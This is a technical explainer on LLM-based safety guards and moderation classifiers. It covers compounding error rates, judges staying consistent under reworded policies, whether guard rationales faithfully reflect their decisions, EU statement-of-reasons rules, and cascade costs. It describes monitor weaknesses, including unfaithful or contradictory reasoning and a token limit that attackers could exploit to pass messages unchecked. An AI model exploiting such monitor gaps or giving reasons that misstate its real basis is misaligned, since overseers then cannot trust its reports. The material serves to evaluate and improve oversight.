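If a guard answers each of eight questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all eight answers are right is

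0.95⁸ = 66%.

The effect on the verdict depends on how the operator combines the answers. Suppose each question has a false-positive rate of 2% and a single flag is enough to block a message. The chance of blocking a harmless message is then

1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%.

To bring the overall false-positive rate back to 2%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.25% on each question. Requiring two flags would cut false alarms to about 1%, but the guard would miss most messages that break only one rule.

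The checklist for threats has the opposite problem, because it flags a message only if all four answers are "yes". If the guard answers each question correctly for 95% of real threats, its recall is 0.95⁴, or 81%.

In practice, mistakes on different questions are rarely independent. A guard that misreads a joke as a threat may also flag it as harassment. If false alarms on all eight questions always occurred together, the overall false-positive rate would stay at 2%. The rate for many eight-question rubrics is therefore probably between 2% and 15%.

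Averaging the answers avoids this build-up of false alarms but can hide a serious violation. On the 20 scales in *Chain of Risk*, a text that scores 5 for physical harm and 1 for everything else averages only 1.2. Li, Hou and colleagues therefore also use the highest score, and count a text as unsafe if any scale reaches 4. Under this rule, if errors on the 20 scales were independent, an error rate of 1% on each would flag 18% of harmless texts. To make such errors less likely, the team averages the scores of two judge models on each scale before applying the cut-off.

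### What OpenAI's multi-policy score means

The same arithmetic helps interpret OpenAI's multi-policy test, in which gpt-oss-safeguard-120b classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy and Safety Reasoner classified 52.2%. Since OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per text, the table shows the per-policy accuracy that would produce these scores if mistakes were independent.

| Policies per text | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Safety Reasoner | Gap in points |
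|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 72.2% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 85.7% | 87.8% | 2.1 |
| 8 | 90.8% | 92.2% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.6 |

A guard that scores 46.3% could therefore get nearly a third of its individual decisions wrong, or fewer than one in 25. If the mistakes cluster on the same difficult texts, accuracy on each policy would be lower than the table suggests.

The test also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a post breaks only the harassment policy, and the guard flags it for both harassment and hate. The test counts this as a failure, but a platform that blocks any violation would still take the right action. Recall and false-positive rates for each policy would be more useful to an operator.

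### Advice on writing policies

The guide *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens, but the guide cites early testing to support the shorter range and encourages developers to experiment. It suggests defining key terms, listing what violates the policy and what is safe, and adding four to six short, labelled examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

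Here is how the forum's rule about threats might look in that format, shortened and with invented wording:

- **Definition:** A threat is a statement that the writer, or someone acting for the writer, will physically injure a real person.
- **Violates:** Direct threats. Conditional or exaggerated threats, if the message identifies the target and describes an injury.
- **Safe:** Fiction, games, news reports, and common figures of speech.
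- **Examples:** "If my landlord comes round again, he'll be leaving in an ambulance" violates the policy. "My mum will kill me if I fail this exam" is safe.
- **Send to a moderator:** Messages that don't make clear whether the target is real.

This policy treats exaggerated threats as violations, so the landlord message is a violation. A more permissive forum could list the same message as safe. Either decision would give judges A and B a shared answer, because they lacked a rule about exaggeration.

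Some evidence suggests that examples improve agreement. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-level agreement between models and experts by 1 to 3 points. But when Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, agreement fell by about 20 points. They suggest that the longer wording changed the meaning and emphasis. DiagSafe's model-written rubrics worked well, but they were based on detailed rules that experts had already revised. An operator who uses a model to draft a policy should therefore test the policy on messages that people have labelled.

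### Changing the words without changing the rules

A judge's verdict should stay the same when someone rewrites a policy without changing its meaning, and change when someone makes the policy stricter or more lenient. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether general-purpose language models meet both requirements when judging records of AI agents' actions. The table applies some of the paper's policy changes to the rule about threats.

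| Change | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | "Users must not threaten anyone" becomes "No one may be threatened by users" | no |
| Vocabulary | "must not threaten" becomes "are prohibited from threatening" | no |
| Position of exceptions | The exception for fiction moves from the end of the rule to a separate section at the top | no |
| Strictness | "any threat" becomes "clear and significant threats" | yes |

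Three annotators checked that the first three kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning. Because a model can change its verdict even when nothing in the prompt changes, Weng and colleagues also ran each original prompt three times. They then calculated

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a rerun.

If 3% of verdicts change on a rerun and 8% change after a rewrite, the excess is 5%.

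The main test used four inexpensive models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning produced up to 9.1% excess verdict flips. Moving the exceptions caused the most excess flips for three of the four models. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

Weng and colleagues' main figures don't fully support their conclusion that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Switching to a lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as the worst harmless rewrite. Even so, a 9.1% excess is a serious problem for anyone comparing two chatbots whose safety scores differ by only a few points.

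After rewrites that kept the meaning, between 18% and 43% of all flips happened on clear cases, which the team defined as records that human annotators labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. The team deliberately chose ambiguous records for half of this sample, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark, so clear cases could account for a larger share of flips on ordinary data.

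A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, had no excess flips after these rewrites, so better models may largely solve the problem. Even so, 31% of its flips were on clear cases. That could be very few verdicts, because the 31% is a share of its flips, not of all records.

Operators can run the same test on a guard, but they need to test both rewording and strictness. Llama Guard 4 barely responds to the policy it receives, so it would probably pass the rewording test easily and fail the strictness test. Training on contradictory policies, the method used for CoPE, targets the ability that the strictness test measures.

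*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that rewording the messages being judged, which were English instructions, changed most guards' verdicts no more than rerunning the guards did. Heavier rewording did increase the share of changed verdicts for Gemma 4 26B, but only from 0.6% to 1.6%. Recall changed little, and the largest drop was 1.3 points, for gpt-oss-120b on terse instructions.

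The false-positive rate changed more. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered it by 4.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and raised it by 3.0 points for Qwen 3.5 9B. A 3-point rise would be a serious failure for a service that can accept false positives on only 1% of harmless messages, so operators should include different writing styles in the messages they use to set the threshold.

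## Do the written explanations show why the decision was made?

A guard may flag a message for a reason other than the one in its written rationale. A moderator who reads "The user threatens a named person, which rule 4 bans" will normally assume that the guard flagged the message because of the threat. People who reword policies or settle appeals based on a rationale rely on the same assumption.

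A rationale can be good in four different ways:

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A person can follow it | Ask people to read it |
| Consistent | The verdict follows from the stated reasons | Compare the rationale with the verdict |
| Correct about the policy | It applies the right rule, as written, to what the message says | Compare the rationale with the policy and the message |
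| Faithful | The stated reasons are what produced the verdict | Change the message, the reasoning or the model's internal state, and see whether the verdict changes |

Suppose a user of the forum that bans threats against real people posts, "If my landlord comes round again, he'll be leaving in an ambulance." A guard outputs, "The writer threatens to injure a real person, and the policy bans conditional threats. Unsafe." This rationale is readable, matches the verdict and applies the policy correctly. But if nearly every training message with the word "ambulance" was a threat, the guard may have learned to flag the word. It would then also flag "My landlord left in an ambulance after a fall, and I'd like to send flowers," and allow "If my landlord comes round again, I'll break his legs." In that case, the rationale describes a rule that the guard doesn't apply. A reader could discover this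 by testing the guard on the other two messages, but not by rereading the rationale.

A rationale can also be faithful but wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a faithfulness benchmark, counts flawed reasoning as faithful if the model used it to reach its answer. RSafe's reasoning about Clark Kent's address may be an example, if the privacy rule it cited did produce the verdict.

Unfaithful reasoning is well documented in general-purpose models. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question, then look for cases where the model used the hint. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of those cases. But the rates depend on how researchers grade the reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), three grading methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by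 up to 12.9 percentage points.

### Does the verdict come before the reasoning?

Na, who found no accuracy gain from reasoning in small guard models, also ran two tests of whether the reasoning affects the verdict.

In the resampling test, the guard wrote new reasoning for the same message several times, and Na took a majority vote of the verdicts. The final verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs.

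The other test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. Na recorded the guard's state at an early, a middle and a late token of its reasoning. Na trained the probe on the late state, where the guard gives its verdict, and applied it to the two earlier states. The probe's confidence that the message was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early and the late token. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is set before it writes the reasoning, which only justifies that verdict.

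Na adds an argument from information theory. A guard generates its reasoning R from the message X and some random sampling. If Y is the correct label, then

I(Y; R | X) = 0,

which means that R contains no information about Y beyond what X already contains. As Na acknowledges, this leaves a gap, because reasoning could still make the answer easier to compute. The numbers 47 and 86 fully determine their product, so writing down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282 adds no information. Most people still need those steps to reach 4,042.

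Na tries to close the gap with the resampling result. If reasoning changes the verdict the guard would have given without it in at most a share ε of cases, it can correct mistakes in at most that share of cases. Na takes 5.08% as the measurement of ε.

But the resampling test doesn't measure ε, because it compares verdicts reached after different pieces of reasoning, while ε requires a comparison with the verdict reached without any. Suppose a guard misjudges 20% of messages without reasoning, and its reasoning always corrects them. Resampling the reasoning would change none of the verdicts, but ε would be 20%. Kazemi Rad and colleagues did compare verdicts with and without reasoning in the AdaGuard study. On messages where the guard chose to reason, the reasoning changed about 40% of verdicts, although many of those changes were for the worse.

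The probe test looks at timing more directly, but its result is hard to interpret. A confidence of 0.67 is low for a settled verdict, because reasoning guards usually give their verdict token a probability close to 0 or 1. The probe may have detected something less specific, such as a dangerous subject. Na doesn't report how often the early reading predicts the final verdict, which would be the most useful figure. In Apple's study, the verdict on at least one harmless prompt changed to "unsafe" during the reasoning, so it wasn't settled early.

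A stable verdict therefore shows that random variation in the reasoning rarely changes the outcome. The verdict would be stable whether the guard decided first and justified later or reasoned carefully to the same conclusion every time. But if the guard cited a threat in one run and swearing in the next, and the verdict stayed the same, the guard probably didn't need either reason. Na doesn't say whether this happened.

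Experiments that alter the reasoning give better evidence. *Lie to Me* describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Yaldiz and colleagues tested moderation models by swapping the reasoning between messages. This nearly always flipped the verdict, so the verdict did depend on the text in those models. However, the swapped text also pointed to a different conclusion, which the model could have copied while ignoring the reasons. A finer test would change only one reason, for example by replacing "the target is real" with "the target is fictional".

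### When the verdict contradicts the reasoning

A guard can write that a message is dangerous and then label it safe. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports allowing the message, but the guard labels it unsafe. The paper reports both in a guard with ordinary training on rationales.

To measure the problem, they have a language model score each output from 1 to 10 on two questions: does the rationale apply the policy correctly, and does the verdict follow from the rationale? The overall score is

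S = λ × (policy score) + (1 − λ) × (verdict score),

where λ sets the balance between the two. They then train a guard to score higher:

1. DeepSeek-R1 receives a policy with 25 categories of risk, a message and the correct label, and writes a rationale.
2. The team discards rationales with a low S and trains a Qwen2.5 model on the rest.
3. They identify the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that matter most for writing the rationale, and those that matter most for the verdict. They summarise the activity of each group as a vector, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict.
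4. They continue training with an extra loss that keeps these vectors close to v_R* and v_Y*, their values on highly consistent examples:

L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖².

The last term, weighted by η, preserves the relationship between the two vectors. The table shows what each part contributed for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | F1, prompts | Score S, prompts | F1, replies | Score S, replies |
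|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.9% | 8.02 | 68.1% | 8.42 |
| Without the filtered rationales | 75.9% | 9.13 | 77.9% | 9.30 |
| Without the vector loss | 81.1% | 9.11 | 80.8% | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.6% | 9.39 | 81.7% | 9.41 |

Both kinds of contradiction became less common, but the average score doesn't show how many remain. An average of 9.4 could mean that nearly every output has a small flaw, or that 5% of outputs score 2 and the rest score about 9.8. An operator would care much more about the second case.

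The score also covers only consistency and correctness about the policy, because the judge model is given only the text, not what produced the verdict. A guard that reacts to the word "ambulance" could still score 10. Direct preference optimisation, the method used for GuardReasoner, scored higher than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36 on prompts in that comparison), though its F1 was about a point lower. Wang and colleagues describe the consistency gained from preference methods as surface-level. They designed the vector loss to improve deeper consistency, and it worked better than a similar loss applied to randomly chosen heads. They didn't test whether changing ConsisGuard's rationale changes its verdict.

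The score may still be useful for finding mistakes. F1 was also lower on messages with low scores, so an operator could send those messages to a person for review.

Training can lead a guard to write explanations that contradict its labels. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) first rewarded a guard for using the same keywords as a reference explanation. The guard could therefore label a message harmful, argue that it was harmless and still earn a high reward. The paper replaced this reward with one from a judge model, which requires a correct label and an explanation that supports it.

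OpenAI didn't train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning directly, and it warns that the reasoning can misstate the policy. Reasoning that misstates the policy might still be faithful, meaning that it shows why the model made its decision. If the model applies an exception for jokes that isn't in the policy and allows a threat because of it, a developer can find the mistake by reading the reasoning. Rewarding the model for reasoning that sounds correct could remove the exception from the text while the model kept applying it.

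How often a model's output departs from its reasoning also depends on the task. *BEAVER* (2025) tested two general-purpose reasoning models on ten prompts per task, with 50 samples of reasoning for each prompt. When the models decided in their reasoning to refuse a toxic request, one still gave a risky answer in 5.8% of cases and the other in 3.0%. When they drafted secure code in their reasoning, the final answer was risky in 22% and 49% of cases. A safety verdict is more like a decision to refuse than like writing code, so the refusal figures are probably a better indication of how guards behave, though ten prompts is a very small sample.

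### Arguing both sides

A guard trained on rationales that a larger model wrote after seeing the label learns to write arguments for only one side. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ARBITER, to write arguments for both. It writes the strongest case that a prompt is safe, the strongest case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then picks the stronger case, labels the prompt and, if the label is "unsafe", lists the exact phrases responsible. Each case can be up to 24 tokens long and the comparison up to 40.

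The Llama model wrote its own training examples without seeing the labels. Training then uses the labels to teach it the correct winner and shift the comparison towards the correct side. The loss weights the label and the phrases ten times as heavily as the reasoning.

Two people checked ARBITER's reasoning on 200 prompts, half of them unsafe. One found that the final label matched the comparison in 85.5% of cases, the other in 85.0%. In the remaining cases, about one in seven, the comparison suggested a different label or didn't make clear which label to expect. The named winner matched the label 99.5% of the time, so nearly all the mismatches were between the comparison and the named winner.

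The comparison was correct about 80% of the time. Based on its error rates on the full test set, ARBITER's labels would be correct about 86% of the time on an equal mix of safe and unsafe prompts, so the label was probably right more often than the comparison when the two disagreed. That's good for accuracy, but it means the label depends on something besides the written argument. The low weight given to reasoning in training might explain this.

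The cited phrases come with a better test. Islam and colleagues deleted them from prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, ran the guard again and measured the average fall in the probability of "unsafe". If p₀ is the original probability and p₁ is the probability after deletion, the measure is

average of (p₀ − p₁).

The original probability averaged 0.99. The table gives the averages after deletion when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

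| Dataset | One phrase deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Removing the phrases the guard cited and measuring the effect on its verdict provides evidence about faithfulness. On Aegis 2.0, the verdict clearly depended on the cited phrases. On WildGuardMix, the guard still leaned towards "unsafe" on average after all the cited phrases were removed, so its list left out much of what the verdict depended on.

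The test doesn't compare the results with deleting other phrases of the same length, so it doesn't show that the guard picked the most important ones. It also leaves out harmless prompts that ARBITER wrongly flagged, the cases where a developer most needs to know the cause. The study doesn't alter the written arguments to see whether they affect the label.

### Explaining reasoning that has no words

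*RealGuard* uses a guard that reasons in hidden states, as LR-Guard does, and a separate model that turns those states into an explanation on request.

Training starts from GuardReasoner, which writes separate reasoning for each of its three labels. Over three stages, the team replaces the written reasoning with a hidden state, one label at a time. In use, the guard updates its hidden state up to six times, stopping early if it gives an end-of-reasoning token a probability above 0.7. The largest version averages 1.6 updates.

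The explainer, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, takes the conversation and the hidden states as input and learns to write shortened versions of GPT-4o's original rationales. Training it doesn't change the guard. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then judges whether each explanation is acceptable, meaning broadly consistent with the conversation and detailed enough to support a judgement. In a check of 386 explanations, people agreed with this judge 94.8% of the time.

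| What the explainer sees | Acceptable, 3B guard | Acceptable, 8B guard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and hidden states | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Hidden states only | 38.1% | 59.0% |
| Conversation only | 83.8% | 83.8% |

The explainer in the last row has no access to the guard's hidden states, and so no information about how the guard reached its verdict, yet 83.8% of its explanations are acceptable. Acceptability is therefore very weak evidence of faithfulness. Access to the hidden states adds three or four points, but some of that gain could come from their revealing which verdict the explanation should support.

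In one example from *RealGuard*, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and the chatbot says it isn't. The guard wrongly labels the reply harmless, and the explainer writes that the reply provides factual information without negative implications. A reviewer in a hurry might accept that explanation. *RealGuard* does not claim that its explanations reflect what caused the guard's decisions, and it acknowledges that fluent explanations can support incorrect ones.

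Researchers could test this design by giving the explainer one conversation together with the guard's hidden states from another. If the explanation barely changes, it comes from the conversation rather than the guard's reasoning.

### Explaining a score

Direct-label classifiers don't write rationales, but developers can still investigate their verdicts. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) mentions three tools that explain a model without changing its design. LIME removes words at random, measures how the score changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP divides the score among the words by averaging how much each word adds in different combinations. Influence functions estimate which training examples contributed most to a prediction, which could help trace a bias such as the one that made OpenAI's early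 classifier flag "black women."

Here is how SHAP would treat the landlord message as two phrases, with invented scores:

| Text the classifier sees | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.05 |
| "If my landlord comes round again" | 0.10 |
| "he'll be leaving in an ambulance" | 0.30 |
| Both phrases | 0.90 |

The ambulance phrase raises the score by 0.25 on its own and by 0.80 when the landlord phrase is present, for an average of 0.525. The landlord phrase raises it by 0.05 on its own and by 0.60 when the ambulance phrase is present, for an average of 0.325. The two averages add up to 0.85, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.90. Neither phrase raises the score much alone, which suggests that the classifier responds to the conditional threat. If the ambulance phrase alone had scored 0.88, a developer would suspect the shortcut from the earlier example.

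These numbers come from the classifier's own scores, so they are more likely to be faithful than a rationale that a model was trained to write. However, they are harder to read and don't show which part of the policy applies. Category scores help by identifying the rule, but neither method shows why an exception for fiction doesn't apply.

Probes can help check how a classifier handles exceptions, such as one for fiction. A developer could train a probe to detect from the classifier's internal vector whether a message is fictional. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the vector contains this information, but the classifier might not use it. To find out whether the verdict depends on this information, the developer would have to remove it from the vector and check whether the score changes.

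A guard can also cite phrases without written reasoning. LEG, an encoder that labels a prompt and marks its unsafe words, had an F1 of 79.6% at finding the annotated phrases in Aegis 2.0, compared with 76.4% for ARBITER. But ARBITER generalised better, scoring higher in five of six comparisons on datasets that the models hadn't trained on.

An operator can also have a language model write a rationale for a direct-label verdict on request, as Na proposes. RealGuard's conversation-only explainer gives a rough idea of the quality to expect. Such a rationale may help a reader understand the policy, but it is a second opinion from a model that did not make the decision.

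### Who uses the explanation

Faithfulness matters most to a policy writer debugging a rule. If a rationale cites the rule on conditional threats but a single word triggered the verdict, rewriting the rule won't help. Faithfulness is easy to test with a guard that reads its policy. The writer can edit the sentence that the rationale cites, run the message again and see whether the verdict changes. Doing this for a few dozen messages would show how often the rationales identify the right sentence.

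An appeals reviewer can decide whether a post broke the rules without knowing how the guard worked. A rationale is useful to this reviewer if it leads to more accurate or faster decisions. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) tested this with professional moderators from an online platform. Structured explanations, which highlight the harmful parts of a post and explain why they are harmful, saved 1.34 seconds per post, or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts, with no loss of accuracy.

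In a survey, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations. Most said they looked at generic explanations only when in doubt (80%) or ignored them completely (12%). ARBITER's list of phrases is closer to the format they preferred than a paragraph of reasoning is.

The study doesn't show that explanations make decisions more accurate. The moderators were experienced and already performed very well, which left little room for improvement. Appeals also differ because they contain a larger share of the guard's mistakes. Suppose a rationale raises reviewers' accuracy from 95% to 97% when the guard is right, but lowers it from 70% to 50% when the guard is wrong, because a fluent argument is persuasive. The table shows the overall effect.

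| Share of the guard's verdicts that are wrong | Reviewers' accuracy without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 85.0% | 78.2% |

These figures are invented, but the same rationales that do almost no harm in routine review could be harmful in appeals. A good experiment would give moderators both correct and incorrect verdicts, some with a rationale and some without, and report accuracy separately for each combination.

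*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, recommends fast, automated decisions for easy cases and well-reasoned explanations for hard ones, which human experts then decide. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares people and reasoning models on moderation dilemmas and suggests that the amount of reasoning a model produces could identify difficult posts for human review. Sorting cases this way may not require faithful reasoning, because the length of the reasoning can indicate difficulty even if its content is misleading.

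### Reasons owed to users

Users whose posts are removed want to know why. *Watch Your Language* (2023) notes earlier findings that explanations often improve behaviour in online communities, but that communities have struggled to provide them at scale. Automated rationales could make this feasible.

In the European Union, explaining such decisions is also a legal duty. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. When a service restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the affected user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The duty covers demotion as well as removal. Under *Article 17*, the statement must include:

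- whether the service used automated means to make the decision or to detect the content, where that applies;
- for allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and an explanation of why the content is illegal on that ground;
- for content that breaks the terms, the contractual ground and an explanation of why the content is incompatible with it;
- clear information about how the user can challenge the decision.

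According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, where outsiders can study them.

These items concern the rule and the content, not the model's internal computation, so a service can comply using a direct-label classifier. For the landlord message, it could combine a category score with a highlighted phrase: "Our automated system flagged your post under rule 4, which bans threats of injury, including conditional ones, because it says that your landlord will be 'leaving in an ambulance'. You can appeal here." A template that only read "This post breaks our rules on violence" would be much harder to defend as clear and specific.

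A reasoning guard can write a more specific statement for an unusual post, such as an explanation of why an exception for fiction doesn't apply. The service then has to check that the statement describes its actual terms. OpenAI's warning about gpt-oss-safeguard matters here because a user who is given an invented rule as the reason for removal will prepare an appeal against the wrong rule. To reduce that risk, the service could have the guard return only a rule number and the relevant phrase, and could itself copy the rule's wording from its published terms.

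## Cost, delay and systems that combine both types

Writing a rationale adds cost and delay to every check, even though most messages are harmless and nobody will read the guard's reasons for allowing them. Operators therefore need to know how large the extra cost is and whether they can limit written reasoning to the messages that need it.

### Why written reasoning is slow

A language model can read a whole message in one step because it has all the words from the start and can process them in parallel. But it has to write one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A guard that writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token verdict therefore needs 101 steps in a row, while a guard that returns only a score needs one.

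Na turns this into a formula. If a reasoning guard has N_r parameters and writes T tokens of reasoning, and a label-only classifier has N_c parameters, then

cost of reasoning guard / cost of classifier ≳ (T + 1) × N_r / N_c.

Na estimates that LeanGuard, the small label-only encoder, gives about a hundredfold saving. For 100 tokens of reasoning and Na's model sizes, the formula gives a larger saving of about 317-fold (101 × 1.24 / 0.395).

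The guard needs to process each token only once, but the formula assumes that it reprocesses the entire message for every token it writes. When a decoder processes a token, each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses again when processing later tokens. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The server can therefore keep them in memory instead of recomputing them, which is called key-value caching.

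A common approximation is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. For a 512-token message, the longest that LeanGuard reads in Na's main comparison, and 100 tokens of reasoning:

- LeanGuard performs 512 × 2 × 0.395 billion = 0.40 trillion operations.
- The reasoning guard performs 612 × 2 × 1.24 billion = 1.52 trillion operations.

The reasoning guard therefore needs only 3.8 times as much computation, mostly because its model is larger. A label-only version of the same 1.24-billion-parameter model would need 1.27 trillion operations, so generating the reasoning adds about 20%.

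The delay is much longer than these figures suggest. A chip has to read every parameter from memory to write one token, and that takes far longer than the arithmetic. A hypothetical chip might perform 300 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second, with each parameter stored in two bytes. On that chip, the reasoning guard would take 4.2 milliseconds to read the message and 1.24 milliseconds to write each token, or 128 milliseconds in total. LeanGuard would finish in 1.35 milliseconds.

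| Reasoning guard compared with | Na's formula | Computation with caching | Delay on the invented chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 317 times | 3.8 times | 95 times |
| The same model giving only a label | 101 times | 1.2 times | 30 times |

So Na's hundredfold figure is a fair estimate of the difference in delay, but it overstates the saving in computation by a factor of more than 25.

The operator's cost falls between the two. If a server writes reasoning for ten messages at once, it uses each reading of the parameters for all ten, and the chip time per message drops to about 17 milliseconds. That is 12 times LeanGuard's time instead of 95 times, and larger batches narrow the gap further. Each user still has to wait for all 100 tokens.

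Reasoning also adds proportionally less computation when messages are longer. For example, 100 tokens of reasoning add only 1% to the computation needed to read a 10,000-token conversation.

### Who has to wait

Na gives no measured times. Artificial Analysis timed guards on 450 prompts, sending one request at a time to servers with recent Nvidia chips. This measures how long a user waits when the server is quiet, but not what each check costs when it's busy. The time for OpenAI's moderation model isn't directly comparable with the others, because Artificial Analysis could reach that model only through OpenAI's own service.

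Ponak and colleagues write that live-chat services have mostly used fixed classifiers because each check by a generative model takes seconds. That delay is plausible for larger guards. In its announcement of Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, ROOST (2026) says that reasoning models generate hundreds of intermediate tokens per decision. An 8-billion-parameter guard that wrote 300 tokens would take about 2.4 seconds on the hypothetical chip.

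Users don't always notice the delay. Artificial Analysis points out that a guard can check a prompt before or while the chatbot processes it. The delay is harder to hide when the guard checks replies, because the operator may have to hold back text until the check is done. A guard that wrote 100 tokens of reasoning after each sentence of a ten-sentence reply would write 1,000 tokens, probably more than the reply itself.

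Na's example of a strict deadline is a robot whose guard must approve each action within one step of its control loop. If the controller updates ten times a second, the guard has 100 milliseconds. On the hypothetical chip, LeanGuard would easily finish in time, while the reasoning guard would miss the deadline. The length of written reasoning also varies, so an engineer can't count on a fixed delay.

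### Turning reasoning on and off

Some guards let the operator turn reasoning on or off. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* recommends turning it off for standard safety policies, where speed matters, and on for complex or unfamiliar custom policies. In NVIDIA's tests of the model, reasoning helped only on custom policies.

The extra delay is modest because the reasoning is short. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught. The guard writes one sentence identifying the request as illegal activity and another noting that the chatbot refused, then gives its verdicts, for a total of roughly 60 tokens. With reasoning off, it writes only its verdicts on the prompt and the reply, which take about a dozen tokens. Reasoning therefore makes the output about five times as long in this case.

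The documentation's settings limit the guard's output to 400 tokens, and its sample code for reading custom verdicts treats a message as safe if it finds no verdict. If an operator used both, any message that made the guard reason past the limit would get through, and an attacker could try to write such messages. Operators could prevent this by blocking messages that have no verdict or sending them to a person.

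NVIDIA's configuration file sets one reasoning mode for the whole deployment. But a marker at the end of the guard's prompt controls the mode, so an operator with a way to select messages could turn reasoning on for only those.

### Screening everything with a cheap classifier

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every message and passes the suspicious ones to a costlier guard. Suppose the classifier costs 1 unit per message, the reasoning guard costs 100, and the classifier passes on 5% of traffic. The average cost per message is

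1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units,

compared with 100 units for running the reasoning guard on everything.

The next table shows how this cascade handles a million messages, 1% of them harmful. The calculation assumes that the classifier catches 95% of the harmful messages, and that the reasoning guard flags 90% of the harmful messages it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
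| All messages | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Messages the classifier passes on | 9,500 | 40,500 |
| Messages the reasoning guard flags | 8,550 | 2,025 |

The cascade has 85.5% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate. The reasoning guard doesn't receive the 500 harmful messages that the classifier missed, so even a perfect guard couldn't raise recall above 95%.

An operator with the same budget but no classifier could run the reasoning guard on only 6% of messages. A random 6% would include about 600 harmful messages, and the guard would catch 540 of them.

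Real classifiers may do worse than the one in this example. With reasoning turned off, Apple's fine-tuned safety model caught 62.6% of harmful messages at a 5% false-positive rate, so a cascade using it as the screen at that setting couldn't catch more than 62.6%. Suppose the same model then reviewed the flagged messages with reasoning on. In that mode, it caught 76.9% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. If the errors in the two modes were independent, the cascade would have a recall of 48% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. That would beat the model without reasoning, which caught 40% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But a harmless message that the model wrongly flags in one mode will often be wrongly flagged in the other, so the actual false-positive rate would be higher. Apple instead combines the modes by averaging their scores, which requires reasoning on every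 message.

A cascade isn't always worth building. On a firearms forum, the first classifier might send 80% of posts to the second model. This would only reduce the average cost per post from 100 units to 81, and the system would miss every harmful post the first classifier didn't send on. The saving is also small if the second model costs only two or three times as much as the first.

ROOST and the moderation company Musubi published *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, a guide to these choices, in October 2026. As Ponak and colleagues summarise it, the guide has operators ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. It then covers when to use a cascade, how to set thresholds and escalation paths, and when a single model is better.

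In 1996, a profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from signing up for AOL because it matched four letters inside the town's name. A crude filter like this would do less damage as the first stage of a cascade, since the second model could correct its false alarms, though not its misses, which it would never see.

The guide came out alongside Musubi's PolicyLM, a decision model fast enough for live chat. Models like this weaken the case for a cascade, because one small model can apply custom rules to everything. Musubi has an interest in that conclusion, but operators can check it by running their own policy through several models and comparing the verdicts. ROOST and Musubi planned to do this at a workshop on October 27.

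### How OpenAI limits the cost

OpenAI uses a cascade for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall find content on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner, the internal model behind gpt-oss-safeguard, then reviews it.

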